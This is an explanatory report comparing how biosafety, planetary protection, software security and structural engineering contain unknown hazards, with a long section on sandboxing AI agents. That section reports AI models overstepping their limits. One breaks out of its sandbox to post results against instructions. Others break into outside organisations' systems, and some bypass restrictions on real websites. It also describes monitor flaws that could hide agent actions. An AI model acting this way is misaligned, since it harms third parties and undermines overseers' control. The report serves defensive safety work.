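The World Health Organization (WHO) gives laboratories more freedom to choose safeguards based on a risk assessment. Its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* (2020) sets core requirements for all laboratories. A laboratory adds heightened control measures, or maximum containment, if its assessment of the agent and the planned work calls for them. WHO dropped the older practice of matching each risk group to a biosafety level. It gives the example of COVID-19, where people ran rapid tests for the virus outside laboratories, but some laboratory work on it needed heightened measures.

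CDC also treats risk assessment as its core principle and accepts that no single document can identify every combination of risks and precautions, but it differs in recommending biosafety levels for particular agents and tasks. For example, in its *Agent Summary Statements*, CDC recommends BSL-2 for growing a first culture of anthrax from a patient's sample and BSL-3 for growing large quantities. CDC describes these recommendations as a starting point and the list of agents as incomplete.

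The two manuals may well lead to the same precautions for a familiar virus, but they could lead to different ones for an agent with little data. Under the older American rule, the laboratory starts at BSL-3 and needs evidence to move to a lower level. WHO's scheme starts from the core requirements and adds precautions only when there is a reason to, so the outcome depends on how cautiously the assessor treats missing information. WHO's approach uses limited resources better, but it relies more on the assessor's judgement.

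### Samples from another planet

Nobody knows whether Mars has life, so a mission that brings back Martian rock has to plan for organisms no one has ever seen. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes the policy that space agencies follow. COSPAR (2024) bases it on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and harmful changes to the Earth's environment from returned material.

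COSPAR (2021) puts every mission that returns to Earth in Category V. If scientific opinion holds that a body has no life of its own, the return is unrestricted. All other missions are classed as "restricted Earth return". They must never crash destructively on arrival, and they must contain all unsterilised material from the other body and any unsterilised hardware that touched it. COSPAR has since rewritten the policy, but the European Space Agency's handbook (ESA, 2026) still uses the restricted category.

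As with the biosafety levels, a celestial body gets the easier treatment only if evidence supports it. COSPAR has applied similar reasoning to outbound missions, which could carry Earth's microbes to places where life might exist. Under a new policy, missions to icy worlds are in Category III by default (COSPAR, 2026). Some of these worlds previously had a lower category or none.

For the restricted category, ESA requires that the chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres (a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre) or more across must not exceed one in a million during the first 100 years after launch from Mars (Stoll, 2026, *2025 ESF MSR study*). Spread evenly, that is one in 100 million a year, a tenth of the limit that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch for frontier AI. The comparison is loose, because the AI limit applies to mass deaths and a released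 particle might harm nobody.

Setting the limit on release lets engineers design the capsule without knowing what a Martian organism would do on Earth. They still have to show that the capsule meets the limit. They cannot test this by landing a million capsules, so they have to combine estimates for each seal and each way the landing could go wrong. The result still depends partly on their having thought of every way the capsule could fail.

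### Where the particle size came from

*Mars Sample Return Backward Contamination* describes a guideline from the late 1990s that set the same one-in-a-million limit for particles of 0.2 micrometres or more. ESA then asked the European Science Foundation (ESF) to recommend a level of assurance, and the foundation's experts were cautious because they could not properly evaluate the threat. ESA adopted 0.01 micrometres after the foundation's report (European Science Foundation, 2012). A particle of that size has a twentieth of the earlier diameter and 1/8,000 of the volume.

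ESA can accept a fallback limit of 0.05 micrometres if aiming for the main limit of 0.01 micrometres would weaken the overall assurance, but the mission must show that it cannot reasonably do better, and independent reviewers must check this. Stoll explains that the fallback is less than half the diameter of the smallest free-living microbe observed reproducing by itself. The main limit is also smaller than the smallest known viruses, which are a little under 0.02 micrometres across.

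All these comparisons are with life on Earth. The rule does not require a list of Martian diseases, but it depends on the assumption that nothing much smaller than Earth's smallest microbes and viruses could do harm. Harmful Martian life with a different chemistry might be smaller than that. The margin below known microbes allows for some surprise, but nobody knows how large it needs to be.

The foundation reviewed the rule in 2025 and kept both sizes, with 0.05 micrometres as the size at which no release is acceptable, but changed some of the reasoning. Stoll reports that the reviewers wanted to use JCVI-syn3.0, a laboratory-made bacterium with very few genes, to help estimate how small a working cell can be. They also wanted engineers to consider the grains that might carry an organism as well as the organism itself.

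Scientists had taken some comfort from the belief that microbes from extreme environments on Earth do not cause disease in people. The reviewers also recommended weakening this assumption, because such microbes could still endanger people with weak immune systems. They asked for continued monitoring of research on prions, which are infectious proteins without genes.

The review judged that the planned samples posed less risk than material from deep underground, where life would have more shelter from radiation, but it found no grounds for relaxing the requirements. Cowing (2026), in *Mars Sample Return Campaign*, reports a proposed protocol for testing whether returned material is safe to release from containment.

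### The Apollo quarantine

In 1969, NASA tried to contain unknown organisms by quarantining the first astronauts to walk on the Moon. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (Degroot, 2023) describes the plan, which covered the crew, their equipment, the samples and the spacecraft. NASA assured policymakers and the public that nothing could escape.

Apollo 11's containment failed before the crew reached the quarantine building. IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon, the Apollo 11 crew quarantined* recounts, from Degroot's history, that the capsule vented air during descent and that someone then opened it in the Pacific to let the astronauts out. Either step could have released microbes. Recovery teams could have lifted the sealed capsule onto the ship with the crew inside, but that would have put the crew at risk.

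Degroot thinks that lunar microbes of the kind scientists considered most likely would probably also have escaped from the laboratory that held the rocks. He writes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

Even with a perfect seal, the 21-day quarantine could have revealed only infections that produced symptoms in that time. Containing the crew did not require identifying the organism, but the decision to release them depended on whether they showed signs of infection.

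### Infections and escapes since 2000

Laboratories that handle known pathogens offer better evidence about how barriers perform. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, databases and media reports and found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. They also found 16 incidents in which a pathogen escaped its containment, and in 12 of these it went beyond the laboratory's outer barrier.

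Mistakes in procedure accounted for 69% of the infections. Needle injuries and spills caused about 7% each, and for 9% the cause was unknown. Equipment sometimes failed too, as four of the escapes illustrate:

| Escape | What went wrong | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|
| SARS virus, Beijing, 2004 | Procedural error | 747 people exposed, 11 cases |
| Foot-and-mouth virus, Pirbright, England, 2007 | Old, damaged drains leaked | Contamination of nearby farms |
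| Anthrax, Dugway, Utah, 2015 | Staff shipped samples they had not fully inactivated | No known infections |
| *Brucella* bacteria, Lanzhou, China, 2019 | A vaccine factory used expired disinfectant | 10,528 infections |

The staff in these cases were working with familiar pathogens, but knowing the hazard did not prevent the leaks. An unknown agent would also have escaped through the same drains or past the same expired disinfectant.

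These counts cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how much laboratory work took place. For example, Blacksell and colleagues found 251 infections with pathogens in risk group 2 and 39 with the more dangerous pathogens in group 3. If laboratories did 100 times as much work with group 2, the infection rate in group 3 was about 15 times the rate in group 2. If they did only twice as much, it was about a third of the group 2 rate.

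The counts are also incomplete. Reporting is often voluntary, and Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023) notes that few countries require it. A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. It adds that most causes are unknown or under-reported, so the 69% for procedural errors may reflect which accidents people write up as much as how infections happen.

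### What makes a barrier credible

A safety case that relies on containment should therefore support the barrier with evidence that does not depend on an absence of past incidents. A physical barrier helps because a sealed wall holds back particles even when workers are inattentive, whereas a disinfectant works only if someone checks its expiry date. Most real containment combines physical barriers with procedures, because people and waste have to leave the room. The same distinction matters for the sandboxes that isolate AI agents.

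Laboratories also have to test the barrier regularly. ABSA International reports that the current BMBL clarifies the annual performance tests for BSL-3 laboratories and recommends that they verify their decontamination procedures. BSL-4 laboratories inspect essential containment and life-support systems every day.

Such tests have limits when the agent is unknown. Laboratories commonly check a steam steriliser with bacterial spores that are hard to kill. Passing shows that the machine can kill those spores and anything less resistant, but prions can survive an ordinary cycle. An airflow test depends less on biology, since it measures which way the air moves. A reviewer can ask which organism or particle each test used, and why an unknown agent should be easier to stop.

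A laboratory that chooses its own starting containment level for an uncharacterised agent may be tempted to choose the one it already has. Writing down the default in advance, along with the evidence that would justify a lower level, reduces that temptation.

### Mirror bacteria

Some scientists have concluded that no barrier would be good enough to contain mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Chemists have made mirror proteins, including some that can copy mirror DNA, but a whole cell is far more complicated.

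In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. Some of the group had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves. They reasoned that immune systems, which detect many microbes by the shape of their molecules, would often fail to recognise mirror-image molecules. The viruses that infect bacteria could not reproduce in mirror cells, and many predators would have trouble digesting the cells. A mirror bacterium that escaped might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

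The group did not think that containment solved the problem, even if engineers made the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. People make mistakes, and someone could remove the dependence or release the organism deliberately. Even a very good barrier may be insufficient. If each of 100 laboratories has a one-in-a-million chance of a release each year, the chance of at least one release over 50 years is about 0.5%. That might be acceptable for a treatable disease, but not for an organism that could spread worldwide and that nobody could recall. In the harm formula, the barrier makes *q* small but does not limit *h* or *A*.

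Critics point out that this danger is inferred, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. Parts of the immune system might still work against it. It might also starve, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. Supporters of a ban answer that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium would need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals.

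Other objections concern research that a ban might stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, and chemists who study them worry that restrictions will spread to their work. The 2024 group did not oppose making mirror molecules. It also estimated that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. Critics can cite that estimate as a reason to wait, while supporters can cite it as a reason to decide before anyone has invested much in building one.

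In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. By the start of 2026, few scientists defended creating a mirror bacterium, and the main disagreement was over which earlier steps to restrict. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to build proteins, is a difficult case because it could make mirror drugs much easier to produce but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell.

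Scientists could propose not building mirror bacteria only because they had first worked out what reversed molecules might do to an immune system. A laboratory that followed only the general rule for unknown agents might have built the organism in a BSL-4 facility. A safety case that relies on containment should therefore state what finding would lead the developer not to build the system at all, because even the strictest containment may be too weak.

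## Isolating software and AI agents despite unknown vulnerabilities

Pathogens escape laboratories through accidents such as a leaking drain or a human mistake, whereas people who attack computers search for weaknesses. AI agents have started to do this too. Software engineers have spent decades building barriers against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they have a long record of how such barriers hold up against deliberate search.

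### Why patching listed flaws is not enough

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never permitted. CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, gained about 40,000 entries in 2024, roughly 110 a day. The American government database that analyses these entries fell thousands of entries behind that year. A patch repairs one of these flaws, and only on computers whose owners install it.

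Developers sometimes fix a flaw without recognising that it is a security problem. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* describes an example in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's source code had contained the fix since February 2026, but nobody knew that the error affected security, and the developers did not release a new version. People went on using the flawed version until OpenAI found the problem while testing its own defences.

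Defenders therefore also use measures that work against flaws that nobody has listed. Many of these measures deal with memory errors, which Microsoft and Google have each blamed for about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in some of their largest products. Older languages such as C do not stop a program from writing past the end of the memory it has set aside for an item. An attacker who sends the right input may be able to overwrite important data or instructions and take control.

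| Measure | What it prevents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | Running instructions that an attacker has sent in as data | The attacker cannot misuse instructions already in the program |
| Address randomisation | Relying on a known location in memory, because the system moves parts of the program each time it starts | The attacker cannot guess or learn the new locations |
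| Control-flow integrity | Making the program jump to places its own code never leads to | The permitted jumps are harmless, and changing data alone does no damage |
| Memory tagging | Using an address to reach memory that belongs to something else, because the processor checks that their tags match | Tags seldom match by chance, and the attacker cannot learn them |
| Sandboxing | Reaching files, devices or networks that the program does not need | The software that enforces the boundary has no usable flaw, and the permitted connections are safe |

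An engineer can switch on any of these without knowing which line of code contains the mistake. But the first four assume that the attack begins with a memory error and then continues in a particular way. Attacks using Heartbleed, a flaw made public in 2014, did not continue that way. They caused many web servers to send back pieces of their memory, sometimes including passwords. The attacker ran no new instructions and redirected nothing, so the first three measures did not prevent the leak.

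### How the barriers have held up

In 2004, Hovav Shacham and colleagues at Stanford University tested address randomisation on a 32-bit computer, the usual kind at the time. The system could place the relevant part of memory in any of 65,536 positions. Their attack on a web server repeatedly guessed the position and succeeded after 216 seconds on average.

If the layout stays the same between guesses, an attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average. The attack in this test made about 150 guesses a second. Choosing a new layout after every wrong guess only doubles the expected number of guesses. Adding more possible positions helps far more. At the same speed, 28 bits of randomness, a common setting on 64-bit Linux systems, would take about ten days to defeat, and 40 bits would take more than a century. These figures don't apply if a second flaw reveals a location, because the attacker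 then doesn't need to guess.

Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere proposed control-flow integrity in 2005. By 2014, several groups had defeated the looser versions that were practical to run. *Control-Flow Bending* (2015), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested the strictest fixed set of permitted jumps that would still let a program work, and found that powerful attacks remained possible in five of six programs.

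Memory tagging, a newer safeguard, has 16 possible tags in recent Arm processors, so a stray access has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching if the system assigns tags at random. In 2024, a research group reported that it could learn a tag in under four seconds with more than 95% success. An attacker who can't learn the tag but can try 16 times has about a 64% chance of at least one match, though each failure may crash the program and alert its owner.

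These measures are still useful. Attackers often need to combine several flaws, when one used to be enough, and the price of an attack has risen. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, and in 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million. Rising demand may explain part of the increase.

Determined attackers still get through. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the product's maker has released a fix. Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, up from fewer than 80 in 2024 but below the record of about 100 in 2023. The count leaves out undetected attacks and, like the counts of laboratory infections, doesn't give a failure rate.

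### Removing a flaw or raising the cost of using it

Some measures make a type of flaw impossible, while others make it more expensive to exploit. If each attempt costs *k* and has a chance *q* of working, and the attempts are independent, the expected cost of a successful attack is:

*C* = *k* / *q*

Address randomisation and memory tagging reduce *q*. A safeguard that removes the flaw makes *q* zero for attacks that need that flaw, so needing fewer resources per attempt does not help the attacker.

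Programming languages such as Rust come closest to removing memory errors, because they reject most code that could cause them. Google began writing new parts of Android in such languages, and the share of Android vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Programmers can still switch off the checks where they need to, and these languages don't prevent weak passwords or programs that give the wrong person access.

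Non-executable memory is harder to classify because it blocks one technique almost completely but leaves the flaw in place. Attackers responded by misusing instructions already in memory. Control-flow integrity has a similar limitation. A safety case should therefore specify whether a measure removes the flaw, blocks one way of using it or makes an attack less likely to work.

The difference matters more when attempts become cheap. Suppose a human expert spends $20,000 per attempt and succeeds once in ten, so a successful attack costs $200,000 on average. An AI agent that costs $50 per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred lowers that to $5,000. A barrier that makes the agent's success ten times rarer would raise its cost to $50,000, which is still only a quarter of the human expert's cost without the barrier.

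### How AI has changed the cost

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported a similar experiment. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit a flaw in a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. For the hardest task, he turned on address randomisation, non-executable memory, control-flow integrity and a sandbox. The model produced a working attack in just over three hours for about $50. Heelan ran four agents at once, so the whole attempt cost about $150.

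The model exploited known gaps in the protections and did not discover a new way to defeat any of them. The program was also far smaller than the equivalent part of a web browser. The experiment shows that an AI model can cheaply do work that used to take a specialist, but not that it can defeat every system with the same protections.

Finding flaws has become cheaper too. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company ran the search about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. It warned that defences that work mainly by making attacks tedious may become much weaker against attackers who use AI.

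According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, the scores of OpenAI's models on one set of hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% within a few months of 2025. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers find them. But defenders have to find and fix every usable flaw and then persuade people to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only enough flaws for one route in.

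### When the contained system looks for the flaw

Engineers designed most sandboxes to hold malicious or faulty programs, but an AI agent can study its surroundings and try something else when an attempt fails, and it may do so during ordinary work. OpenAI describes an internal model that found a faster way to train a small language model. It had instructions to post the result only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the public project it was working on called for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the result on GitHub. Earlier models were less persistent and had not found a way out.

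Nobody had told the model to attack anything, so developers cannot assume that only hacking tests will lead a model to try to get past its sandbox. Any task that the model cannot finish inside the sandbox may do so.

Many AI companies put each agent in a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a separate computer. According to The Stack, lightweight virtual machines make escape substantially harder but not impossible. The agent also needs some connections to work, and each is a possible way out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They first got out through a service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use.

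### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

That incident led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. Across six of those runs, models reached the internet and then broke into the real systems of three outside organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models reached the internet without breaking a barrier.

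In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models mistook the real systems they came across for part of the test. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another case, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 released ran on 15 real systems.

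The false statement about containment therefore contributed to the harm. When there were signs that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 recognised that they were and carried on, Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model eventually stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If runs had failed independently at that rate, a trial of 10,000 would have had about a 35% chance of revealing the problem. But four of the six came from a single exercise, so the result would have depended heavily on whether the trial included that exercise. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet would have been much quicker. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

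Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also found misconfigurations in its own sandboxes that models had used, although none had compromised outside systems. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to check that each exercise is solvable, and to tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none. A monitor should end any run that exceeds its permitted scope.

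By early October, Anthropic had found more cases, this time outside its hacking tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that models had bypassed restrictions and misused real websites, including some government sites. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, and it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. It also reported that its new detection tools blocked all of these cases in tests. This is useful evidence about those cases, but the developers already knew what to look for.

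### Training without the live internet

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September. It resumed training on 1 October and explained its new arrangements three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The post says that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the company cannot count on them to behave well.

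The models now train without live internet access. They practise searching and using applications in what OpenAI calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents may communicate only with authorised agents. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's aim of a boundary that holds "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

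Stricter isolation is expensive. OpenAI had already said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delay. A stored copy of the web also cannot show how a model would treat a live website. OpenAI accepts that limitation in training until its safeguards are good enough to justify wider access.

Business Standard reports, however, that OpenAI kept the training system connected to some services for measurement, logging and authentication (checking who or what is using a system). OpenAI then had teams of its own agents attack this setup, a practice known as red-teaming. The agents found weaknesses in almost every connected service, and each weakness gave them some limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched software, tightened its network restrictions and informed the vendors.

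Engineers need logs to notice when a model misbehaves, so a logging connection can shorten *T*. But it also gives the model another possible way out, which can raise *q*. Removing the connection would improve containment, but fewer people could see what was happening inside.

The red team also escaped from virtual machines and found ways for agents to communicate between machines meant to be separate. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Human testers could not carry out a search nearly that large. OpenAI used the results to repair its own systems and several widely used open-source programs.

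### What OpenAI's red-team result supports

After this search, OpenAI said that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This does not rule out an easy route that the monitors would notice, a harder one that they would miss, or a route that these agents did not find.

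A route that is easy to exploit but visible to monitors may be acceptable if the monitors can block an action before it takes effect. If they only raise an alarm, the harm may be done before anyone responds. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI believes its monitoring catches every current attempt to bypass security, but that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

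OpenAI has made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training may proceed. Red-teaming provides better evidence than an absence of past escapes because the agents are trying to get out, so a thousand attempts may reveal more than a million ordinary runs. But a thousand failed attempts by copies of one model are not a thousand independent tests. By November, OpenAI had concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

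### What isolation can limit

An agent cannot send anything through a connection that does not exist. Like the kettle's small tank, a missing connection limits harm whatever fault the agent has, and a more capable agent cannot exploit it. The developer still has to show that the connection is missing and that no other connection leads to the same place. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, both believed that their test machines were offline.

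For the connections that remain, a developer can claim only that agents of a stated ability, using a stated amount of computing power, did not find a way through. This supports a low *q* for agents of that kind. It does not limit *h* once an agent is outside, because the damage then depends on how well other people have protected their systems. One flaw may also open many sandboxes if they all run on the same underlying software.

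The narrower claim goes out of date whenever a stronger model arrives, and a model in training keeps getting stronger. Anthropic asks outside testers to first have the model under evaluation try to escape, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. This avoids relying on an older, weaker model to test the barrier, but a model that conceals its aims might find a flaw and not report it. A developer can reduce that risk by also using other models and human testers, and by repeating the search as training continues.

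Offline training also protects outsiders only while the model stays offline. Customers want agents that can use live websites and the customers' own files, so a developer eventually has to reopen many of the connections it removed. OpenAI says it then relies more on alignment (how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) and on controls in the surrounding system. The containment argument in a safety case for training therefore does not automatically apply to the released product.

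## Adding margins and damage tolerance for what the analysis missed

Structural engineers, like developers who rely on sandboxes, have to work from incomplete analyses. They allow for this by making a structure stronger than their calculations require and by checking that it would survive the loss of a part.

### Safety factors for structures and chemicals

A safety factor is the load a structure can carry divided by the largest load its designers expect. Suppose engineers expect a footbridge to carry at most 10 tonnes of people and apply a factor of 2, so it can carry 20. It will then hold an unexpected crowd of 15 tonnes. It will also hold the expected 10 tonnes if the steel is 30% weaker than the supplier promised, because it can still carry 14. But if the 15-tonne crowd arrives on the weaker bridge, the bridge fails, because both errors use up the same margin.

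The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the safety factor for large airliners at 1.5. Engineers multiply the limit load, the largest load they expect in service, by 1.5 and design the structure to withstand the result. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace the number to US military requirements of 1930 and 1934 rather than to a theory. Aircraft with roughly that much spare strength were already flying safely at the time. Miller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, give smaller factors of 1.4 for crewed spacecraft and 1.25 for missiles.

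Toxicologists use larger factors because they usually cannot test a chemical's dangers on people. They start with the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect in animals, then divide it by several factors. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, explain the usual ones. A factor of 10 allows for differences between animals and people, and another 10 allows for people who are more sensitive than average. If mice tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the reference dose for people is:

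50 / (10 × 10) = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day

A further factor applies if the study was too short to show long-term effects. Another, from 1 to 100, applies if the studies did not test for enough kinds of harm. Clausen and Cantwell point out that the method also assumes a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. They add that learning more does not always justify a smaller factor, since research might show that people are much more than ten times as sensitive as rats.

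### What the extra strength is for

Engineers disagree about what a safety factor covers. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five sources of failure from standard accounts of structural mechanics:

- loads higher than expected
- materials worse than expected
- imperfect theories of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

The NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen give a much shorter list for aircraft and spacecraft. In their view, the factor of safety covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or manufacturing errors, so engineers have to control each of these separately.

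The two lists partly address different questions. If a manufacturer drills a hole in the wrong place, the spare strength may well save the wing. Zipay and colleagues accept this but call it a "serendipitous occurrence", because the designer had set that strength aside for something else. A wing that has lost a third of its strength to an error has no spare strength left for a load above the limit. A safety case should therefore state what each margin is for and not use the same margin to excuse several weaknesses.

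Aircraft sometimes need the margin. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people on board experienced up to 5 times the force of gravity. Airliners typically have a design limit of about 2.5 times gravity, which a safety factor of 1.5 raises to 3.75. The aircraft landed safely, so at its weight that day it was evidently stronger than the minimum. But in 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in a gust well above its design limit.

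### The case for calculating probabilities

Structures with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failing. Suppose two beams each have an average strength of 150 units and carry an average load of 100, so both have a factor of 1.5. Strength and load each have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 10 units for the first beam and 25 for the second. If strength and load follow bell-shaped (normal) distributions and vary independently, the first beam has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing and the second about 1 in 13.

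Supporters of probabilistic design would calculate those chances and add strength where it reduces them most. This avoids wasting material on the first beam and leaving the second one weak. Clausen and Cantwell describe a compromise in which the engineer takes a high estimate from the load distribution and a low estimate from the strength distribution, then applies a separate factor to each.

Hansson accepts probability calculations but argues that they leave things out. Engineers seldom have enough data on extreme loads or unusually weak materials, and two distributions that fit the ordinary measurements equally well may give very different chances of an extreme one. A calculation also cannot easily correct for the possibility that the theory behind it is wrong. Hansson imagines an analyst who shows that a new ship is almost unsinkable and that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for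 each life saved. He thinks a good engineer should still install them, because the calculation may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous.

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both methods. Probabilities help them set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers whose probability can't be meaningfully estimated. The weakness of this position is that it doesn't determine how large the safety factor should be. The lifeboat argument would also support a second set of lifeboats, so someone eventually has to judge how much protection is enough.

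Aviation rules now combine safety margins with probability analysis in one case. When a system such as a flight computer fails and leaves the aircraft in an unusual state, EASA's *K25.1 General*, a European rule, sets a smaller safety factor the less likely that state is. This saves weight, but only for failures that somebody has listed and can assign a probability to.

One argument against reducing safety factors everywhere as analysis improves, reported by Sensburg, Bartsch and Bergmann (1987) in *Ultimate Factor for Structural Design of Modern Fighters*, is that engineers use better analysis to remove material they no longer think they need. Older designs often had extra strength that nobody had calculated, so a structure designed with exact analysis can have less spare strength under the same official factor.

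### A large margin against the wrong failure

A margin applies to a particular load, place and way of failing, as Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains for aircraft. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State failed in a way its margins did not cover. It collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after opening, in a wind of about 42 miles an hour.

The designers had allowed for steady sideways pressure from a wind of about 120 miles an hour. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so the pressure that morning was about an eighth of the design figure. By that measure, the bridge had a safety factor of about 8.

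But besides pushing the bridge sideways, the wind twisted its deck, which was flexible because it was long, narrow and shallow. As the deck twisted, the air flowing past pushed it further on each swing, so a steady wind produced a growing motion that engineers call flutter. The twisting eventually broke the cables that held up the deck. The official investigators found that the bridge could safely resist the steady forces that designers normally considered.

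Stronger steel would not have prevented the twisting, because it is no stiffer than ordinary steel. A deeper deck would have resisted the twisting better, and the replacement bridge has one. Wind had destroyed several smaller suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, so engineers could have identified the hazard, but they did not realise that it also applied to such a large bridge.

A chemical can also cause a kind of harm that its margin does not cover. The makers of thalidomide, a sedative first sold in the 1950s, could not find a dose that killed rodents, so the drug seemed to have an enormous margin. They had not tested it in pregnant animals, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Dividing a dose by 100 is useful only if the harm that matters becomes rare at the lower dose.

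However, a margin can protect against an unforeseen fault if the fault affects the quantity that has the margin. *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes an emergency shutdown at the South Texas nuclear plant in 1995. Three of the reactor's 57 control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, halted less than three inches above the bottom. Radiation had made the fuel assemblies prone to buckling, a problem nobody had recognised in that type of reactor. The reactor still shut down safely because the rods had more stopping power than the reactor needed. The designers could provide this margin without foreseeing the buckling, but they had to know that stopping power mattered.

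### NASA's margins for unknown risks

Margins can also apply to a calculated probability. A probabilistic risk assessment adds up the chances of the accidents that analysts have listed. The actual chance of an accident is usually higher, because analysts miss some accidents and underestimate others. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016), a NASA-funded paper, proposes a margin to cover this difference.

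The method multiplies the calculated risk by a number based on earlier systems. If *K* is the total risk divided by the known risk, then:

total risk = *K* × known risk

*K* minus 1 is therefore the ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk. Suppose NASA accepts a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, and experience suggests that the unknown and underappreciated risk is 4 times the known risk. *K* is then 5, and the known risk must be no more than 1 in 500.

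The researchers drew their evidence from several fields:

- **The Space Shuttle.** In 1982, one estimate put the chance of losing the crew on a flight between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. NASA's later analysis, which included what it had learned from two fatal accidents, put the chance on the first flight at about 1 in 12. Just before the 25th flight, on which the Challenger crew died, the actual risk was about 5 times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time.
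- **Other launch vehicles.** Across 19 systems, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. The risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers corrected each cause of failure once it appeared.
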